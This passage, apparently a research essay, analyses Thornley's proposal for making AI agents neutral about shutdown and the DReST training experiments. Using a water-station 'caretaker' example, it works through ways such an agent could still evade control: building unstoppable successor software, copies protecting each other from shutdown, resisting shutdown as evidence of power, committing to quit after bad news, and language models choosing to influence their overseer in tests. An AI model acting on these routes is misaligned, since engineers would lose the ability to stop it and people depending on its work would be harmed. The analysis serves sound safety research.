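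Suppose developers give the caretaker a bonus worth five good days if the station is ready for handover when the signal arrives. With a discount factor of 0.999, the caretaker acts as though the signal had a one in 1,000 chance of arriving each day. Keeping the station ready is therefore worth up to 0.005 of a good day per day, or about seven minutes of pumping. That might be enough time to keep notes up to date and valves clearly labelled. But if the engineers stopped the caretaker once a month, it would still spend only about seven minutes a day on this, far less than the bonus would justify.

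Marklund and Van Roy interpret the value of the final state as an estimate of future reward. That interpretation would be dangerous here, because the caretaker's bonus would then depend on how much water the station went on to deliver.

Suppose the engineers would normally leave the station off for ten days after a shutdown to investigate what went wrong. The caretaker can spend half a good day setting up a second agent that will start work as soon as the caretaker stops. If the score includes those ten days, setting up the second agent adds a net 9.5 good days to every run that ends with a signal, whatever the run's length. In the run where the signal never comes, the caretaker loses half a good day, but this hardly matters with its usual weights. A neutral+ caretaker therefore sets up the second agent.

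This doesn't violate POST, because the caretaker remains neutral about the length of its *own* run. The engineers can still shut it down, but the activity they wanted to stop continues. If they pressed the button because the water was unsafe, the successor would keep delivering it.

A score that counted good days after shutdown without a limit or discount would also be unusable. If the station could run forever after the caretaker stopped, even a one-day run could have infinite value. Length weights couldn't fix this, because an infinite value multiplied by any positive weight is still infinite.

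A better bonus would depend only on what an inspector could check when the signal arrived, such as whether the tanks were full and the notes were current. The caretaker would then have a reason to prepare a handover but no reason to arrange for its work to continue. But developers can't be sure that a trained agent has learned to stop caring once the signal arrives. A caretaker trained to supply water might come to care about the town's water in general, including water that others deliver after its shutdown.

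### Agents that the caretaker creates

The caretaker might create other agents because they helped it run the pumps, even if nothing after shutdown counted. Soares and colleagues require that an agent have an incentive to create subagents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands. They show that *utility indifference*, a method that compensates an agent for being shut down, fails this test. A utility-indifferent agent that writes software for construction machinery won't give up anything, however little, to make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button, no matter how heavily its shutdown goal penalises machines that keep running.

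Neutrality by itself has a similar weakness. Suppose the caretaker writes software for its pump controllers, and making them respond to the shutdown signal means losing 0.01 of a good day. If nothing after the signal counts, this loss makes every run slightly worse, so the caretaker leaves the feature out and the controllers keep running after the caretaker stops.

Developers can correct this by subtracting, say, 50 good days from any run in which the controllers ignore the signal. A neutral+ caretaker gives weight to runs that end with a signal, so it gives up the 0.01. An agent with utility indifference would not take the penalty into account. Thornley claims an advantage of this kind over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. The comparison seems fair for the pump controllers, but a neutral agent also has no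 incentive to preserve its *own* shutdown button unless developers separately reward it for keeping the button working.

Hudson thinks corrigibility shouldn't include the requirement about created agents. An AI that created an agent nobody could stop would cause a disaster, but so would one that started a nuclear war, and people wouldn't call starting the war a failure of corrigibility. He regards both as failures of *safe exploration*, which means avoiding drastic and irreversible actions. An agent's goals can rule out such actions directly by favouring outcomes that are easier to reverse. He argues that accepting shutdown is different because a ranking of final outcomes can't easily capture it. He acknowledges that safe exploration has no ready-made solution, but thinks solving it separately would make approaches like Thornley's more promising.

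This division of labour fits POST well, since developers can include a dislike of unstoppable successors in the agent's preferences between trajectories of the same length. But it weakens one of the proposal's main attractions, which is that developers have to get only POST right on the first try. If the agent's other preferences must prevent unstoppable successors, developers have to get that part right on the first try too.

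Thornley's separate answer is that an agent's copies will also be neutral. Copying an agent exactly is easy, because its parameters are a long list of numbers. Making an equally capable agent that isn't neutral is much harder. The original would probably have to train the new agent, and would then face the problem of ensuring that the new agent did what the original wanted. He also thinks people could watch for this more easily than for any other form of resistance.

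The argument is persuasive for exact copies, but a caretaker doesn't need to copy itself to delegate work. It could write ordinary control software, which needs no preferences and keeps running until something stops it. It might also use another company's agent, which may never have been trained for neutrality. The caretaker wouldn't face the difficulties that Thornley describes in either case.

Thornley also gives an example in which a neutral agent would create a robot to resist its shutdown. A coin toss will decide whether a money-making agent can earn $3 or nothing at the third timestep, and the robot protects the agent from early shutdown only if the toss goes well. A larger share of long runs then have the good outcome, so their average value rises from $2.50 to about $3.33, while the value of short runs stays the same. A neutral agent builds the robot if it is free. If the robot costs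 $1, the agent loses a dollar in short runs and an average of about 17 cents in long ones, so it doesn't build it. He expects such arrangements to cost enough in practice to be rare, and recommends that people make them more expensive.

Even exact copies can resist each other's shutdown when they share a job. Suppose one caretaker runs the north station and a copy of it runs the south station, and each counts the good days at both. The engineers decide to shut down the southern caretaker tomorrow and leave its station idle. The southern caretaker will give up nothing to prevent this. But the northern caretaker will keep running, and it will count one fewer good day each day after the shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would give up as much as 999 good days to keep its copy running.

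Each copy is neutral about its own shutdown, as Thornley says, but not about the other's. If a single signal stopped both caretakers, both runs would end at once, and neither caretaker would give anything up to avoid it. But the engineers would then have to stop both whenever they wanted to stop one. Alternatively, developers could score each caretaker only on the water from its own station. The northern caretaker would then lose its reason to protect its copy, but also its reason to lend the south a spare pump.

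## What does the agent infer from having lasted a long time?

A neutral agent compares its options one trajectory length at a time. To judge what an option would give in a ten-year run, it has to suppose that the run lasts ten years, and this changes what else is likely to be true. For example, a caretaker still at work after ten years probably has patient engineers and sound pumps.

Suppose the caretaker begins its first day believing that its engineers are equally likely to be lenient, with a daily hazard of 0.01, or strict, with a daily hazard of 0.5. (Thornley doesn't discuss this or the other caretaker cases below, which apply his definitions.) Lenient engineers would end the run on day 10 with probability 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0091, and strict engineers would do so with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. Shutdown on day 10 therefore favours lenient engineers by about 9 to 1, and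 shutdown on day 20 favours them by about 8,700 to 1. Shutdown on day 1 favours strict engineers by 50 to 1.

These inferences are sound, and an ordinary maximiser of expected utility would make them too. But it would weight each length by its probability, so the chances would average out to even odds. A neutral+ caretaker uses its fixed length weights instead. With a daily discount factor of 0.999, it puts about 99% of the weight on runs of ten days or more, so the weighted chance of strict engineers is only about 0.6%. On its first morning, it can know that the odds are even and still plan as though its engineers were almost certainly lenient.

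The bias depends on the job. If the caretaker could work for at most five days and gave each length equal weight, it would plan as though the engineers were 90% likely to be strict.

### Harms that end the run early

Once the caretaker has assumed a trajectory length, whether the engineers are lenient makes no further difference. A problem arises when whatever makes an early shutdown likely also does damage before the shutdown.

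Suppose the caretaker can try a new disinfectant on its first day. There is an even chance that it works well, which gains one good day, and an even chance that it makes people ill, which the caretaker's score counts as a loss of 100 good days. The daily hazard is 0.5 if people fall ill and 0.01 otherwise. On average, trying the disinfectant loses 49.5 good days. But illness makes a short run more likely, and the caretaker gives short runs very little weight. It therefore acts as though the chance of illness were 0.6%, counts the experiment as a net gain of about 0.4 of a good day, and tries the disinfectant.

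Retraining could correct the recklessness in *Work or Steal* because the agent's score had left out the wrongness of stealing. The caretaker's score already includes the illness, so developers would have to count it at about 160 times its real size to cancel the distortion, and that multiplier would change whenever the hazards changed. They could instead set the length weights to match the real chances of each length, but those chances depend on whether the caretaker tries the disinfectant, and one set of weights can't match the chances in both cases.

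Thorstad argues that a shutdown request gives an agent reason to think that continuing may end very badly, and he expects many agents to want to stop once they take this into account. A neutral caretaker can learn the same thing from a request once it arrives. When it plans ahead, however, it focuses mostly on runs in which nobody stops it for years, and in most of those it did nothing alarming.

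### Resistance as evidence of power

Thornley discusses a case, *Evidence of Power*, in which the same kind of inference makes resistance look attractive to an agent that cares only about paperclips. If the agent resisted shutdown and was still running at the second timestep, it would take this as a sign that it was powerful, and would expect to make ten paperclips then instead of two. The table gives the total number of paperclips at each trajectory length, with the probability of that length in brackets. The last column adds these totals, giving each length equal weight.

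| Option | One timestep | Two timesteps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (0.9) | 3 (0.1) | 4 |
| Resist with many resources | 0 (0.1) | 10 (0.9) | 10 |
| Resist with few resources | 0 (0.8999) | 11 (0.1001) | 11 |

In the first two rows, allowing shutdown is better in a short run and resisting is better in a long one, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice and a neutral agent may resist. ReSIC, the condition that guarantees compliance, is false here. Neutrality+ does settle the choice, but wrongly. With equal weights, the agent always resists. It would allow shutdown only if a two-timestep run counted less than a seventh as much as a one-timestep run.

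Thornley notes that an agent can face such cases even if it follows causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. The agent only has to treat the length of the run as evidence, not its own choice.

He gives several reasons to expect little trouble in practice. One is that lasting *without* having resisted also suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals. He thinks this will usually outweigh the evidence about the agent's power, since agents are likely to be more uncertain about human compliance than about their own abilities.

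That seems reasonable for a new caretaker but less so for an old one. A caretaker that had survived twenty days would already put the odds that its engineers are lenient at about 860,000 to 1, so it could learn almost nothing more about them from another quiet year. It would still never have tried to resist, and would know as little as before about whether it could. New engineers would restore some of its uncertainty about leniency, at least for a while.

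Thornley also argues that all these effects fade as the agent becomes surer of its estimates, whereas the resources spent on resisting always count against resisting. Long service does make the agent surer. With ten years of records, the caretaker knows closely how much water the station can deliver, and outlasting one more attempt to stop it would hardly change its estimate. But in an endless job even a small change is worth a lot. At a discount factor of 0.999, if surviving after resistance raised its estimate of daily output by 0.1%, the increase could be worth up to one good day, ten times the 0.1 of a good day it might spend flattering an engineer.

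The third row of the table illustrates another of his replies. Succeeding with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power than succeeding with a great deal, so the agent prefers the feeble attempt, which improves its chance of reaching the second timestep by only 0.0001. For a single decision this is reassuring. A caretaker could repeat the attempt every day, though, and if that cut its daily hazard from 0.001 to 0.0009, its expected service would rise from 1,000 days to about 1,111. An agent that has run a station for years may also know of ways to resist that are both easy and effective. (The more reliably they worked for any agent, the less their success would reveal about this one's power.)

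Finally, people can make resistance less attractive to agents. Besides training agents to dislike it, Thornley suggests pledging to stop supporting or trading with any agent that resists. Like the penalty for a disconnected button, this works best if it lasts as long as the benefit does. For example, the town could refuse to supply spare parts to a caretaker that had resisted.

### Managing the news

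In *Evidence of Power*, resisting happens to make the long runs look better. An agent could also arrange this deliberately, which Soares and colleagues call *managing the news*. The agent commits itself in advance so that good news leads to long runs and bad news to short ones. The average long run then looks better, even if the agent's prospects haven't improved.

In Thornley's coin-toss example, a robot protects a money-making agent from early shutdown only after a winning toss. The agent earns $2 in any run that ends early. If the run is long, it earns $2 after a losing toss and $5 after a winning one.

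| | Chance of a short run | Long run, losing toss | Long run, winning toss | Average of long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2.50 |
| Robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $3.33 |

(Thornley's text has the robot act after heads, which is the losing result, but his figures fit a robot that acts after tails.)

The same effect explains why mixing two lotteries with the same third one can reverse a neutral agent's preference, which violates Independence. In Thornley's proof, lottery X gives 1 in a short run and 6 in a long one, while lottery Y gives 1 and 5. A neutral agent prefers X, even though X has only a 20% chance of a long run and Y has an 80% chance. Now suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the agent gets the lottery it chose or a long run worth only 1. In the mixture with X, these poor runs make up five in six of the long runs, so the average long run is worth about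 1.83. In the mixture with Y, they make up five in nine, and the average is about 2.78. Short runs are worth 1 in both mixtures, so the agent now prefers the mixture with Y.

Thornley accepts that managing the news is a downside of Neutrality but thinks it is unlikely to be a serious problem. The agent must commit itself before the news arrives. Suppose the money-making agent sees a winning toss and has built nothing. Allowing shutdown would then earn it another $1 in a short run and another $4 in a long one. Resisting costs $1, so it would earn only $0 in a short run and $3 in a long one. So a neutral agent allows shutdown, no matter how much resisting would improve its chance of a long run.

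Commitments also take resources. With equal length weights, the agent will not build the robot if it costs more than about 42 cents. When a commitment is cheap enough to be worth making, he expects its cheapest form to be easy to see. In one variant, a covert robot costs $1 and an obvious one costs 50 cents, but the obvious one has a 99% chance of provoking immediate shutdown. The neutral agent still builds the obvious one, so people can respond.

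Thornley expects the remaining commitments, which are easy to make and also happen to be hidden, to be "fairly benign". The agent would probably commit to shutting itself down immediately after all but the very best news. This would bring it close to the highest average it could get at each length, so also committing to resist shutdown after the best news would add little. Even if it made that commitment, it would resist only when the best news arrived.

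### The caretaker that leaves when the station fails

Whether it is benign for an agent to shut itself down depends on what people need it for. Suppose the pumps work on day 1, and the station then has a 50% chance of failing permanently. Whether or not it fails, the engineers have a 10% chance of ending the run after day 1, and otherwise end it after day 3. The caretaker can write an automatic rule that raises the chance of shutdown after day 1 to 99% if the station has failed.

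| | One-day run | Average three-day run | Equally weighted sum | Expected good days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.9 |
| Rule | 1 | 2.98 | 3.98 | 1.9 |

A three-day run without the rule contains three good days if the station works and one if it doesn't. The rule changes this so that the station works in nearly all three-day runs. It doesn't increase the water supply, but a neutral+ caretaker writes it anyway, and so arranges to leave just when the town needs someone to warn residents and organise water tankers.

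Giving the caretaker credit for emergency work reduces the incentive without removing it. If each day of such work counts as 0.2 of a good day, the rule still raises the sum from 3.2 to about 3.98. The caretaker now gives up something that counts toward its own score, because the average three-day run is better without the emergencies.

This problem gets worse if, as Thornley predicts, the agent leaves after all but the very best news. Suppose the station never fails, but after day 1 the caretaker receives one of ten equally likely forecasts, which put output on each remaining day at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of normal. The caretaker gets its highest sum by leaving after any of the nine lower forecasts, including the one for 90%. The town's expected supply then falls from about 2 good days to about 1.2.

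The commitment still lets people shut the agent down, which is what matters most to Thornley, but it can harm people who depend on the agent's work.

### How much would it take to deter the rule?

In the three-day example with no credit for emergency work, the caretaker would not adopt the rule if doing so lost more than about 0.49 of a good day at each length, or nearly twelve hours of pumping. Thornley's general argument that commitments are costly looks weak for routine operations. Control software is full of conditional instructions, such as stopping a pump that overheats. Writing them would be part of the caretaker's job, and adding one more might take a few seconds.

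The agent would find it no harder to bind itself to the rule, because once the station had failed, cancelling the rule would only make a longer run more likely, and a neutral agent won't give up anything for that. The engineers could probably see the rule, as Thornley expects, but they might approve it because an instruction to shut down after a serious fault looks like ordinary safety engineering.

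When the duty is endless, it takes a far larger loss of water to deter the caretaker. Suppose the station has a 0.001 chance of failing permanently each evening, and a rule that always works would shut the caretaker down the evening it fails. With a discount factor of 0.999, the caretaker's score is about 500 without the rule and 1,000 with it, because the rule makes every day of every run a good day. The caretaker would therefore give up almost half of each day's water to have the rule. If the engineers' true hazard were also 0.001, the town could expect about 500 good days from a caretaker without the rule, and as few as 250 from one that had given up as much water as it was willing to.

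Engineers can prevent the simplest version by keeping the shutdown signal out of reach of any software the caretaker writes. Developers can also try to remove the incentive by changing the caretaker's preferences between runs of the same length. The incentive exists because some of those runs are luckier than others. If the score measured how well the caretaker did *in the circumstances*, a well-handled emergency could count as much as a normal day. A three-day run would then be worth 3 whether or not the station failed, and even a tiny downside to writing the rule would deter the caretaker.

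But a caretaker that loses nothing when the station fails has no reason to maintain it. The score would have to exclude only the failures that the caretaker couldn't have prevented, and somebody would have to decide which those were. That could be very hard if a pipe burst in a station the caretaker had run for fifteen years.

It may be easier to train the caretaker to dislike having such rules. A penalty that applied only when a rule triggered would have to be worth about 1.1 good days in the three-day example and about 1,000 in the endless one. A penalty for each day the rule was in force would only have to exceed half a good day in the endless case, so developers could set it at a full day and leave a wide margin. They would also have to cover indirect versions of the rule, such as an automatic message that reports every failure to whichever engineer is quickest to press the button.

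## How is neutrality trained, and what have the experiments shown?

The case for neutrality applies only to agents that satisfy POST, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and a training algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Suppose developers train a caretaker in a simulation that ends after ten days, or after twenty if the caretaker presses a button. If each good day earns a reward of 1, the short run earns up to 10 and the long run up to 20. Pressing the button half the time earns at most 15 on average, so training pushes the caretaker towards pressing it every time.

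Giving both runs the same reward would not be enough to train neutrality, because every mixture of the two would then get the same average reward. The caretaker would have no incentive to keep choosing at random and could settle on either length by accident.

### A reward that falls with repetition

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* introduced DReST, a reward that makes choosing randomly between trajectory lengths the best policy. The agent goes through the same environment many times. Each run is a *mini-episode*, and a series of them is a *meta-episode*. The reward falls when the agent repeats a length it chose earlier in the series. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths.

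In the *i*-th mini-episode, the reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and *n* is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the series that had the length the agent has now chosen. The number of available lengths is *k*, and *m* is the highest total value the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, after any discounting for delay. All other actions earn nothing.

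Dividing by *m* makes the maximum reward, before the λ factor, the same for every length. If each good day counts as a coin worth 1, a perfect ten-day run earns 10/10 and a perfect twenty-day run earns 20/20, so both earn 1. In the exponent, (*i* − 1)/*k* is the number of times each length would have come up so far if the agent had chosen every length equally often. A length that has come up more often than this earns less than its normal reward, and one that has come up less often earns more.

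Suppose λ is 0.9, a series has four mini-episodes, and the caretaker runs the pumps perfectly each time.

| Mini-episode | Length chosen | Earlier runs of that length | Exponent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Short | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Short | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Long | 0 | −1.5 | 1.17 |

This series earns 4.02. A fourth short run would have earned only 0.85, for a total of 3.70. A caretaker that tosses a fair coin each time earns 4.01 on average, and one that chooses the short run three times in four earns 3.93.

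The calculation also shows why the agent mustn't see its earlier choices. If it saw them, it could earn 4.11 every time by strictly alternating between lengths. It would then always choose whichever length was due, rather than having no preference between them.

The caretaker still has an incentive to work well. If the pumps fail on half the days of a run, that run earns half as much, whatever its length. Thornley and his coauthors prove that in any series of more than one mini-episode, a policy that maximises expected reward gets the highest possible scores for how randomly it chooses between lengths and how well it performs at each length.

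### Two measures

The *Neutrality score* measures how random the agent's choice of length is. If *p*(*l*) is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*, the score is the entropy of these probabilities:

−Σ *p*(*l*) log₂ *p*(*l*).

With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. With *k* lengths, the maximum is log₂ *k*. An agent can score well and still violate the Neutrality condition.

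The *Usefulness score* is the share of the best achievable result that the agent gets, given the length of its run:

Σ *p*(*l*) × (expected score at length *l*) / (best possible expected score at length *l*).

If the caretaker chooses each length half the time, and gets all ten good days in short runs but only fifteen of twenty in long ones, its Usefulness score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. If it always stopped after ten good days, it would score 1, because the measure doesn't count the good days lost by not running longer. Thorstad objects to this kind of loss.

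### The first gridworld study

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, posted online in 2024 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025, tested DReST on very simple agents. They moved around a *gridworld*, a small board of squares with walls and coins. In the main gridworld, a run ended after four timesteps, or after eight if the agent stepped on a shutdown-delay button. The coins were worth 1, 2 and 3, and the agent could take each one only once. The best short run collected the coin worth 2, and the best long run collected the coin worth 3.

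Thornley and colleagues used a tabular version of REINFORCE, an algorithm that directly adjusts the probability of each action. Some other algorithms estimate the value of each action and choose the best, and their standard versions can't learn to choose at random. Ten agents each trained on 2,048 series of 64 runs, with λ = 0.9. Ten *default* agents had the same number of runs but simply earned the value of each coin.

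After training, the DReST agents averaged 0.99 for Neutrality and 0.90 for Usefulness, while the default agents averaged 0.20 and 0.94. The default agents almost always pressed the button, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time and usually took the best coin for the resulting length. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents, because every run trained both habits at once.

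An agent that never presses the button prefers short runs, so it isn't necessarily safer than one that presses it half of the time. A more capable agent with this preference might try to get itself shut down, for example by behaving badly on purpose.

The formula requires developers to know *m*, the best possible score at each length, which they often won't know in realistic work. To test how much this matters, Thornley and his coauthors left *m* out in another gridworld, where they fixed one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's. The Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. They suggest that a lower λ would widen this range.

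With two lengths, an agent that scores 0.5 chooses one of them about 89% of the time. It still lacks a preference by the behavioural definition, and Thornley and his coauthors think the argument against costly shifts still applies to it. That seems fair, but the more often an agent chooses one length, the more it behaves as if it preferred that length.

### Gridworlds the agents had not seen

Those agents trained and performed in the same gridworld, so their results are weak evidence of how they would behave in new situations. In *Towards shutdownable agents*, posted in April 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on many gridworlds and then tested them on new designs. They used two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, with λ = 0.9 and series of 32 runs. In both algorithms, a part called the *critic* predicts future reward. Under DReST, the reward for the same situation depends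 on earlier runs that the agent can't see, so there was a risk that the critic's predictions would keep fluctuating and disrupt training.

The boards were at most five squares by five, and each offered a shorter and a longer run. There were 976 boards for training and 200 for testing. The test boards were eight rotated or mirrored versions of each of 25 designs, none of which appeared in training in any form. The table gives averages over five training runs of 100 million timesteps each.

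| Agents | Usefulness, training boards | Usefulness, test boards | Neutrality, training boards | Neutrality, test boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.769 |

So the disruption didn't prevent learning, and much of the randomness carried over to new boards. More surprisingly, DReST agents were more useful than default agents on the test boards, by about 11% with PPO and 17% with A2C. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training boards.

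That may be right, but the comparison somewhat favours DReST. Cullen and her coauthors tried 48 combinations of settings for PPO with DReST and 18 for PPO with the default reward. The A2C agents also had no bonus for randomness during training, though developers often add a small one and it can limit memorisation. A default agent with better protection against memorisation might have closed some of the gap.

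A Neutrality score of about 0.75 is also hard to interpret because it is an average over boards. An agent would get this score if it chose one length about 79% of the time on every board, or if it chose evenly between lengths on three boards in four and always chose the same length on the fourth. In the second case, the agent would have a definite preference on a quarter of the boards and so would violate POST there. Cullen and her coauthors describe the choices as random in each environment, but the average alone can't establish this.

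Training on a wider variety of boards greatly improved Neutrality on the test boards. After 20 million timesteps, PPO agents scored 0.52 when trained on only the 34 basic designs and 0.81 when trained on all 976 versions. A2C agents improved from 0.44 to 0.75. Agents thus need to see many different environments, and under DReST they must also repeat each one many times.

Longer series and lower values of λ give a stronger incentive to vary the length, but they can make training unstable. If an agent chooses one length 31 times and then switches to the other, the formula multiplies its next reward by about 5 at λ = 0.9, 32 at λ = 0.8, and 46,000 at λ = 0.5. Cullen and her coauthors warn that such extreme values lead to low Usefulness.

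### Language models

Cullen and her coauthors also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the gridworlds. A typical prompt describes two coins. The model can reach the less valuable one straight away, but it can reach the other only by pressing a button that gives it more time. It then picks one of five courses of action. The 400 training prompts used coins worth up to 25, and the 1,000 test prompts used coins worth between 30 and 55.

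On the test prompts, the DReST model chose the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times, and never chose a worse option. Over five training runs, it averaged 0.97 for Neutrality and 1.00 for Usefulness. The default model pressed the button every time, so it scored 0 for Neutrality and 1 for Usefulness. The DReST model took considerably longer than the default model to reach full Usefulness.

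The model had to answer before giving its reasons, and the reasons seem to fit whichever answer it gave. In one sample, its reason for not pressing the button was that pressing it would bring no immediate advantage in collecting coins, although according to the prompt, pressing it put the better coin within reach. The model's choices are random in the behavioural sense, but they don't show that a model would choose at random after thinking the decision through.

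In another test, the model could influence the person who would shut it down. In one prompt, the model has a 90% chance of early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of late shutdown with 46. Influencing the overseer lowers the chance of early shutdown to 25% and raises the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5, but it reduces the payoff at each length, to 8 coins for early shutdown and 30 for late. Across 100 such prompts, default models chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time and DReST models 47% of the time.

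The drop is large, but a neutral model would *never* choose to influence the overseer here. The 47% rate is about what we would expect if the model had learned to answer at random whenever a question mentioned shutdown. A capable agent that chose this way would resist shutdown about half the time, even when resisting made it worse off at every trajectory length.

Later work gives a better test of this worry. In October 2026, the same researchers reported that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their earlier results with language models. They reran the experiments on four larger models, randomised the order, and had the models reason before answering. The new results replace the figures for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the June version of *Towards shutdownable agents*.

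The new prompts describe office tasks, such as summarising a legal case, with two possible shutdown times. On types of task absent from training, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for Neutrality and at least 0.99 for Usefulness. When they could pay to make a longer run more likely, they did so 5 to 20 percentage points less often than default models. For Qwen3-14B, the rate fell from 87% to 68%.

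On prompts where giving up some score at one length to change the odds of the two lengths raised the expected score only slightly, the rate at which Qwen3-14B did so fell from 71% to 45%. Extra randomness alone would not have taken the rate below 50%. The DReST models still changed the odds at least 95% of the time when this improved the score at one or both lengths without lowering it at either. POST training therefore seems to move these models closer to Neutrality, though they remain far from it.

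### What the experiments leave untested

| Experiment | Lengths on offer | Longest run | Did the task end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main gridworld, REINFORCE | 2 | 8 timesteps | Yes |
| Gridworlds, PPO and A2C | 2 on each board | 3 timesteps in the paper's main example | Yes |
| Coin prompts, Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | One written answer | Yes |
| Overseer prompts, Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | One written answer | Yes |
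| Office-task prompts, four larger models | 2 | One written answer, about imagined runs of 100,000 timesteps or so | Yes |

None of these agents had an indefinite responsibility. The coins in the gridworlds disappeared once an agent took them, so unlike the caretaker, no agent earned a steady reward for each extra timestep. Each environment also offered at most two trajectory lengths. A caretaker could run for any of thousands of lengths, and without a longest one, it isn't clear what *k* should be.

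The gridworld agents could also determine exactly how long a run lasted, by pressing the button or leaving it alone, and the PPO and A2C agents could see how many timesteps remained. A caretaker can only make some lengths more likely than others, and nobody can tell it how many days it has left. The language models faced uncertain shutdown times, but they made a single choice between options laid out in the prompt. They didn't have to find ways to influence shutdown or keep a service going after choosing.

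Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents and environments are simple, and they plan to test language models on longer computer tasks. They also acknowledge that training POST robustly might be as hard as training good goals, in which case it would be a poor backstop for agents with bad goals. They expect POST to be easier because it is a simple condition and developers can readily observe which length an agent has chosen, but they had not yet compared the two.

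Cullen and her coauthors leave tests of Neutrality+ to future work, and none of these experiments tried to train particular length weights into an agent. DReST rewards an even spread of choices between lengths, but that doesn't determine how the agent will weigh a loss in short runs against a gain in long ones. This matters particularly for upkeep, because a caretaker could score perfectly on both measures and still refuse every overhaul that took more than a week to produce a net benefit.

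## Where might the training fail for an agent that never finishes?

Several parts of the training method work best when there are few trajectory lengths and developers know a lot about each, but a caretaker could run for any number of days. None of the papers applies DReST to an endless job. The calculations below apply its formula to the caretaker, with λ = 0.9.

### Too many lengths

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* defines its two measures as sums up to a longest possible length. Without a longest length, the caretaker can't choose evenly between lengths, and the Neutrality score has no maximum. The highest possible score is 1 with two lengths and 10 with 1,024, and it rises by 1 each time the number of lengths doubles.

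A cap on the length makes an even spread possible, but the incentive to aim for it is very weak. With two lengths and series of 32 runs, a caretaker that always chose the same length would lose about 51% of the reward it could get by choosing evenly. With 1,000 lengths, a caretaker that never ran past day 100 would lose only 1.4%, because it would seldom repeat a length in 32 runs. Longer series would strengthen the incentive, but developers would need thousands of simulated runs from each starting point, many of them lasting years.

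Long series can also backfire. In some of them, the policy with the highest expected reward doesn't choose evenly between lengths, contrary to a theorem stated by Thornley and his coauthors. With two lengths and 64 runs, choosing evenly earns 66.9 on average, while choosing one of the lengths only 30% of the time earns about 67.6. The agent gets such a high reward when it finally chooses the neglected length that choosing it less often raises the average. The agents trained with these settings still chose almost evenly, perhaps because their training credited each run only with its own reward.

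Developers could group the lengths into bands and lower the reward when the caretaker repeats a band. The target distribution could make longer runs less likely. A geometric distribution, in which a run has the same small chance of ending each day, seems a natural choice. It has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same average length, and the caretaker could follow it without counting days. If the average were 1,000 days, the first of ten equally likely bands would cover runs of up to 105 days, and the last would cover all runs longer than about 2,300 days. But the caretaker could still prefer the longest runs within each band.

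A better reply is that POST is a condition on pairs of trajectories. Developers could offer two lengths at a time, as the experiments did, and vary the pair, such as 3 or 40 days, 90 or 100 days, and 100 or 1,000 days. The caretaker can always choose evenly between two lengths, and the incentive to do so stays strong. But no training run could include every pair, so the caretaker would have to extend the pattern to lengths it had not seen in training.

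### Not knowing the best possible score

DReST also needs the best possible score at each length, and nobody knows the best possible record for a pumping station over five years. If developers assumed that every day could be good, long runs would fall short of the assumed best, because old pumps break down even with excellent care. Training would then favour short runs.

Thornley and his coauthors reply that a rough estimate is enough, and suggest basing it on the scores agents actually achieve. This could produce the opposite error. Agents early in training are likely to be worst at long-term upkeep, so an estimate based on their scores would be too low for the best long runs. Training would then push later, more skilful agents towards long runs, the preference POST is supposed to prevent.

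Suppose the estimate for long runs is 20% too low. A perfect long run then gets 1.25 times the reward of a perfect short one, until the caretaker has repeated long runs too often. If training credits each run only with its own reward, it settles where long and short runs get the same average reward. The table shows where that happens in series of 32 runs, if half of the available lengths count as long.

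| Lengths available at once | Share of runs that are long |
|---|---|
| 2 | 57% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The error hardly matters with two lengths, where the Neutrality score is still about 0.99. With 1,000 lengths, the caretaker always chooses a long run, because the extra reward disappears only once each long length has come up about two more times than its share, and 32 runs are far too few for that. With ten lengths, each series would need 160 runs to bring the figure back down to 57%.

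This is another reason to train on pairs. Developers can also raise an estimate whenever an agent beats it. The problem therefore looks manageable in a simulator, where they can run the same station many times. It would be much harder to correct if the caretaker learned on the job, because a real station can't be rerun.

### An agent that remembers

DReST depends on the agent not remembering its earlier runs. If it remembered them, training would not encourage it to choose between lengths at random, even though alternating between them would earn only about 0.5% more than random choice over a series of 32 runs.

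A caretaker agent that preferred whichever run length seemed due could be dangerous once deployed. If the engineers had stopped it early ten times in a row, it might treat a long run as overdue and give something up to get one.

Developers can erase the caretaker agent's memory between training runs while letting it remember what happens within each run. They would also have to reset the simulated station, since a maintenance log or a worn bearing could reveal how long the previous run lasted. But once deployed, the agent needs those logs to do its job, so it will have information it never had in training. To address this, developers could give it invented records of earlier runs during training, unrelated to the lengths it actually chose. It could then learn to use the records for maintenance but not for choosing how long a run lasts.

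### Short training for a long job

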